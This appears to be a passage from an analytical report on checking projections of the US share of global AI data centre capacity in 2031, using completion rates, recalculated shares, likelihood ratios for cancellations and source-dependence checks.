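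## What the cases have in common, and how to test a projected share

The graders of Situational Awareness disagreed partly because they read the same prediction differently. Most of the disputes in the eight cases arose similarly, because someone compared a claim with evidence about something else. The table lists the evidence people have used to challenge or check each claim, and the stage the evidence came from.

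| Claim | Evidence used against it | Stage of that evidence | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will host almost 70% of AI compute in 2031 | Two OpenAI agreements and an expansion in Texas | Letter of intent, signed contract, unsigned lease | Not yet due; none of the three is an input |
| Nvidia will invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI will pay Oracle $300 billion | No final agreement with Nvidia; doubts that OpenAI can pay | Letter of intent, signed contract | Nvidia switched to $30 billion of shares; the Oracle contract stands |
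| Stargate will spend $500 billion on 10 GW in four years | Idle joint company; dropped expansion | Plans without final agreements | About 1.2 GW running; OpenAI reports contracts for 10 GW |
| Half of US data centres due in 2026 face delay or cancellation | Satellite images and local filings | Permits and construction | Half the capacity on one list opened on time, and unlisted sites added as much again |
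| The EU will get AI gigafactories and Abu Dhabi a 5 GW campus | Postponed tender; Iranian attacks | Tender, construction | No public confirmation that any of it is running |
| The world will have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Chip makers' revenue | Chips sold | About 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million running |
| China has 5% of AI compute | Customs records and smuggling cases | Chips imported | 7–14% by location |
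| AI investment will reach $500 billion in 2026, and America will lead by years | Company accounts; test scores | Money spent, models released | More investment, but a lead of months |

Late-stage evidence, such as chip sales and company accounts, did the most to settle these claims because it showed how far off a forecast was. News about negotiations mostly showed who would pay for a building or where it would stand. Eight cases are too few to prove a general rule, especially since all of them had usable records.

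### The same mistake in both directions

Critics who count a cancelled data centre as lost capacity make the same mistake as optimists who count an announced one as capacity, because both assume that an announced data centre will be built. Uptime Institute (2026) listed American projects that protesters had stopped or put at high risk in the first six weeks of the year. Nobody had invested in physical infrastructure at any of the sites it described, and it reports that such cancellations usually come while developers are still buying land or applying for zoning.

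Both sides also put projects at different stages into one list. TechDefused summarises the case against Europe 2031 as three deals that have already faltered, although only one of them, the Oracle contract, was binding. Europe 2031 supports its figure for the rest of the world by adding gigawatts from campuses under construction to gigawatts from memoranda of understanding.

Estimates of the value of cancelled projects differ so much that either side can find one that supports its case. Heatmap, an energy news service, estimates that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of American projects after local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, including about $130 billion in the third quarter (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives $64 billion for the same quarter. The News International's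 *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* cites an STL Partners estimate of roughly $77 billion for the United States, including delayed projects. Heatmap considers even its own total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

These totals have no denominator. Random Lengths News reports that the largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, but dividing $260 billion by that figure would not give a cancellation rate, because spending on the cancelled projects would have been spread over several years and many of them belonged to other developers. Heatmap also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled, but that rate covers only opposed projects.

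Converting the money into capacity is more useful. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 7 GW. If the developers' figures cover only land, buildings and utility works, at $12 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would pay for about 22 GW. This range is 3% to 9% of the American capacity projected for 2031, assuming that nobody builds a replacement.

Outdated starting figures are another avoidable source of error. Epoch AI found that the revenue question in the survey of forecasts for 2025 used a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the AI companies' combined annualised revenue, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast would still have been too low with the December figure, since tripling it gives $19.2 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

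### A test in six steps

The procedure below works for any projected share. Each step includes its result for Europe 2031's projection.

1. State the claim as a quantity with a unit, a place and a date. Europe 2031 projects that the United States will host 255 GW of the world's 373 GW of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2031, or 68.4%.
2. Find the inputs that produce it. The American figure is what remains after subtracting 56 GW for China, 21 GW for Europe and 41 GW for everyone else.
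3. Classify the evidence for each input by stage. Europe's 21 GW combines running sites with announced ones. The 41 GW rests on 23.6 GW of announcements plus judgement, and China's share comes from unpublished work. No list of sites supports the American figure.
4. Apply a completion rate to every region, and decide what happens to the chips that a failed project would have used.
5. Recompute the share.
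6. Before looking at new data, write down what result would change the conclusion.

The choice of completion rate involves the most judgement, and the recalculation shows how much that choice matters.

### Which completion rate?

*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives a preliminary forecast, based on data from utilities, in which peak demand reaches 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. The 2032 figure is more than four times the state's record peak. ERCOT believed the forecast was too high and warned that it was "not a prediction of what will be built".

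ERCOT proposed two ways to correct it. It could calculate what share of the large computing sites that had expected to connect by 1 March 2026 had done so, and apply that share to future sites. Or it could include only sites that met the criteria for a new grid study called Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred the second option. According to ERCOT (2026), the state's commissioners agreed in June that this would ground planning "in actual numbers", although the result would not be ready until August.

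A historical rate is quick to apply but assumes that future projects resemble past ones. Screening projects one by one is more accurate, but it needs records that outsiders often can't get, particularly outside the United States. A historical rate with a wide range is usually the practical choice for a world projection.

Utility Dive reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, cut an earlier forecast of demand in 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW. This lowered the total by a third but the expected growth by 57% (70 of 123 GW), because Texas already uses up to about 85 GW. The firm Ascend forecast 120 GW, assuming delays and a success rate of 55.4% for proposed sites.

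For American data centres, the rates range from about 65–75% for projects due in 2025 to 35% for the planned pipeline, the share Bernstein considers credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. Much of the difference probably comes from the stage of the projects. A developer's date can also be unrealistic from the start. SynMax identified 2.2 GW of capacity with announced opening dates before it thought construction could finish, and 99% of that capacity missed its date.

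Other industries have done much worse. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects over three years and found that developers finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* puts the share at 4%, using data from 2025. The 7% figure is too low for AI data centres in general, because green hydrogen is expensive and risky for investors, while AI chip makers can't meet demand. The figure may be a better guide to the European gigafactories, which rely on public subsidies and need public bodies as their main customers.

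Applying a low rate only to the United States would be unfair. STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of data centre investment in Europe. Relative to each region's projected AI capacity for 2031, that is more than six times the American figure of $77 billion. AI World notes that a few very large projects provide much of Europe's projected capacity, so the failure of two or three could lower the European total considerably.

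### The recalculated shares

If every region completes the same proportion of its projected capacity, the world total falls but the shares stay the same. Shares change only when completion rates differ or when chips move between regions. The table uses 70%, the middle of the range for American projects due in 2025, and 50% as a lower rate for Europe and the rest of the world.

| Assumption | United States | World | American share |
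|---|---|---|---|
| As projected | 255 GW | 373 GW | 68.4% |
| Every region completes 70% | 179 GW | 261 GW | 68.4% |
| The US and China complete 70%, others 50%; nobody installs the missing chips | 179 GW | 249 GW | 71.8% |
| Only the US falls short, at 70%; nobody installs the missing chips | 179 GW | 297 GW | 60.2% |
| Only the US falls short, at 70%; the missing chips go abroad | 179 GW | 373 GW | 47.9% |
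| Europe and the rest of the world complete 50%; nobody installs the missing chips | 255 GW | 342 GW | 74.6% |
| Europe and the rest of the world complete 50%; the missing chips go to the US | 286 GW | 373 GW | 76.7% |

With a 30% shortfall in the United States, the American share could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 72%, depending on what happens in other regions. Most commentary on cancelled American projects leaves out those regions, although they affect the share as much as the American total does.

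The United States has 255 GW, and all other regions have 118 GW between them. The shortfall that would end the American majority depends on what happens to the lost capacity. If it disappears, the American share drops below half once the United States has less than 118 GW, which takes a loss of 137 GW, or 54%. If other countries install the same chips instead, the world total stays at 373 GW. The American share then drops below half once the United States has less than 186.5 GW, which takes a loss of 68.5 GW, or 27%.

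The 27% case is extreme. If China got none of the diverted chips, Europe and the rest of the world would have to host about 131 GW instead of 62 GW. They would need land and electricity for it, and some countries would need American export licences. Moving chips to the United States has limits too, because the country would need 31 GW of extra power to receive all the chips from failed projects in Europe and elsewhere.

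The deals at the centre of the criticism are small relative to projected American capacity. Nvidia's abandoned 10 GW plan equals about 4% of it, and the 0.9 GW expansion in Abilene less than 0.5%. If both were lost and not replaced, the American share would fall from 68.4% to 67.4%. The actual effect is smaller because other deals have replaced at least part of both.

These calculations assume that the projected 255 GW of American capacity is correct. Rystad Energy's forecast that 121 GW of announced American capacity will open between 2027 and 2030 allows a rough check. Europe 2031 implies that the United States will have about 35 GW at the end of 2026, so adding the 121 GW gives 156 GW at the end of 2030. If capacity then grows by 25% in the following year, the rate Europe 2031 assumes for the world, it reaches 195 GW, which is 24% below the projection. The American share would be 62% if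 nobody installed the chips for the missing 60 GW, and 52% if they were all installed abroad.

The 195 GW could be much too low, because it includes hardly any projects that developers have not yet announced. In SynMax's test, about half of the capacity that opened within ten months was missing from the original list. The 195 GW could also be too high, because Rystad's total includes data centres that do not run AI. Still, this check is a better reason to doubt the 68% than any cancelled deal. It suggests that an American majority is likely but could be narrow.

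### Setting the threshold beforehand

The claim that America will have a majority needs a different threshold from the claim that its share will be almost 70%. The thresholds must also allow for measurement error. Sources already differ by eight points on the current American share. Epoch AI puts it at 72%, while Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* repeats a figure of 80% from the Europe 2031 group. If the projection of almost 70% were declared wrong at 66%, the verdict would depend mostly on the choice of source.

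A workable rule would count the projection as too high if a source named in advance shows less than 60% of capacity in the United States at the end of 2031, and as too low if it shows more than 77%. The majority claim fails below 50%. These limits are judgement calls, but setting them now prevents either side from choosing a more convenient standard later.

Policymakers can't wait until 2031 for the answer. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so most large sites that will be running at the end of 2031 should be visible from above by early 2030. That is a sensible date for an interim check. Because these sites can be built so quickly, a developer also has several years to replace a project cancelled in 2026.

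Saving a dated copy of the data also helps, because even independent databases change. In April 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, after an industry expert pointed out that some of the buildings were not for AI. Meta had not cancelled anything, but someone comparing two versions of the database without reading the notes could have reported a loss of 200,000 H100e.

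### When one cancellation counts for more than its size

A cancelled project can also be evidence about projects that have not failed yet. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the cancellation if there is a wider problem divided by its probability if there isn't. Multiplying the old odds of a wider problem by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a shortage of finance will leave US capacity 100 GW lower by 2031. A company then drops a 0.9 GW expansion because power would arrive late. The analyst puts the probability of such news at 60% if finance is short and 50% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1.2 to 4, or a chance of about 23%. The expected loss therefore rises from 20 GW to about 23 GW, an increase more than three times the size of the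 dropped expansion.

Suppose instead that lenders refuse to fund a half-built data centre with a signed tenant. If the probability of this is 60% when there is a wider shortage and 15% when there isn't, the ratio is 4. The refusal then raises the chance of a wider shortage from 20% to 50% and the expected loss by 30 GW. All these numbers are invented, but they show why the reason for a cancellation can matter more than its size in megawatts.

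Several cancellations with the same cause should not count as separate evidence. Three independent refusals, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise the chance from 20% to 94%. If all three sites failed because of a single decision by a shared tenant, the analyst should count them as roughly one piece of evidence, which would raise the chance only to about 50%.

Many American projects share tenants and lenders. Hindustan Times, summarising a Financial Times report from October 2026, writes that SB Energy needs $174 billion to meet its commitments and has yet to complete a data centre. Its contracts could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, SB Energy's campuses in Texas and Ohio would face financial difficulty at the same time. In one week that October, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of their value, and bonds that finance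 data centres leased to CoreWeave also fell.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress is increasingly likely to spread from one area to another. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank also warned that trouble at one firm can affect the financing of similar projects, and said that some private lenders had become more selective about data centres.

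Delays can also lead to cancellations. Anthropic can leave a $45 billion agreement with the British cloud company Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. A six-month delay is much more serious for a project with such a clause than for a hyperscaler building for itself.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, however, point out that makers of electrical equipment have three to four years of orders, so if one buyer withdraws, the next in line takes its place. This is a good argument that a single cancellation won't leave equipment unused, but it would not hold if many buyers withdrew at once.

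Abilene is weak evidence of a general shortage of demand, because the site soon had a new tenant. A cancelled site that still had no tenant after a year would be stronger evidence.

A shortage of finance would lower the American share only if it affected the United States more than other regions. This could happen because American projects depend heavily on private borrowing, while governments pay for some Chinese and Gulf projects. A credit crisis is therefore one of the few events that could plausibly reduce both the world total and the American share.

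### Sources that depend on each other

Europe 2031 and AI 2027 both forecast a large American majority, but their agreement adds little confidence because they share sources. Europe 2031 based its world total and its Chinese share on work by AI 2027's authors, and both scenarios use Epoch AI's data. An error in the shared data would affect both.

Averaging two estimates reduces error much less when their errors are correlated. If each estimate has a typical error of 20%, their average has a typical error of 14% when the errors are independent, but 19.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

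Repetition in the news can also make one source look like many. In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) accurately reported Sightline's forecast of delays and added that new capacity had reached a record in 2025. Eight months later, Action News Jax's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) asked in its headline why nearly half of all planned projects were delayed or cancelled. The article came from ProLift, a rigging company. The best defence is to trace each figure to whoever counted it and to ignore how many articles repeat it.

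### Figures from interested parties

Few people who count data centres are neutral. Builders want to appear on schedule, opponents want to appear successful, and research firms sell the data that would settle the argument. These interests are a reason to check the figures, but they do not show that the figures are wrong.

According to Tom's Hardware, SynMax suggested in April 2026 that about 40% of AI data centre sites could be late, and the companies denied the delays. SynMax benefits commercially from doubts about official dates, but its images of the Stargate site in Shackelford County showed six cleared plots with signs of construction on only one. SynMax considered 2027 more realistic than late 2026 for the first building, and the date in the Texas building filing supports that estimate.

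When no neutral figure exists, the first step is to check whether the rival figures measure the same thing. For example, CBRE's count of 6 GW under construction covers only North America's primary markets, according to Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). JLL, another property firm, counted more than 35 GW across all of North America (GlobeSt, 2026), including buildings that companies will occupy themselves. Both numbers could be right, so a range of 6 to 35 GW would be misleading. It is better to give each number with its definition and use the one that fits the claim.

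If a real disagreement remains, an analyst can run the calculation with both ends of the range. Suppose Europe ends up with anywhere from 6 to 21 GW and the United States gets any chips that Europe doesn't use. The American share is then between 68% and 72%, so the disagreement hardly matters to a claim about American dominance, but it matters a great deal to a claim about European dependence, because Europe's share is between 1.6% and 5.6%. Taking the midpoint of two interested parties' figures is a poor substitute, because either party can move it by exaggerating.

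### Scenarios are not quite forecasts

Many people who work with scenarios would object to scoring them. *Hits and Misses* (2025), an article by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. in The Honest Broker, quotes Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, the American think tank where the term "scenario" originated in the 1960s. Kahn called scenarios "simply a more or less imaginative sequence of events" and wrote that only some were supposed to reflect the real world.

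On this view, a scenario can succeed without coming true. According to an essay from the Institute for the Future, the goal is to be "usefully wrong" by alerting readers to possibilities they had not considered. In its research review *Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency reports that several studies found scenarios useful for developing robust strategies and questioning old assumptions. In *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) judged 213 scenarios by how they were developed and what they contained. Frederike Kaltheuner likewise called Europe 2031 "a bet, not a forecast" in the title of her criticism.

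These are good reasons not to mark a story wrong because a character's meeting never took place, but they are less convincing as a defence of its numbers. Pielke argues that a scenario must be somewhat plausible to be useful in practice, and that people should evaluate and correct scenarios. Europe 2031 bases its argument on a specific shortage of compute. If Europe had 25% of the world's AI compute in 2031, the story's premise would have been wrong, however useful the debate had been.

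A single grade for the International Energy Agency's forecasts would hide which scenarios were accurate and how the others went wrong. Pielke's article discusses a comparison of the agency's scenarios with what happened between 1993 and 2022. Scenarios based on existing policies followed total energy demand well. Those designed to reach climate goals had demand levelling off from about 2020, but actual demand kept rising. They also greatly underestimated the growth of solar power and overestimated that of nuclear power.

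Europe 2031 also contains both a forecast and a goal. Its default path gives Europe 5.6% and the United States 68%, assuming that European policy stays as ambitious as it is now, and can be scored as a forecast if that condition holds. The epilogue's 15% for Europe is a goal. Missing it would not make the forecast wrong, though it might show that the goal was unrealistic.

A test should also record how late a prediction came true, while still counting it as a miss if it passed its deadline. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, scored 57% on 69 predictions when it counted partial successes as half. In an analysis of its reports from 2018 to 2024, it scored 75% on industry but only 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment. The two low scores are based on four predictions each, so one more success in either category would have raised its score to 63%. The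 report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. For example, it predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the US-China trade war, which happened after its one-year deadline.

A warning can also lead people to prevent what it describes. If Europe built enough data centres to reach 15% because officials had taken Europe 2031 seriously, the American share would be about 59% and the default forecast would look badly wrong. A fair scorer would record that the forecast's condition had not held and leave it ungraded.
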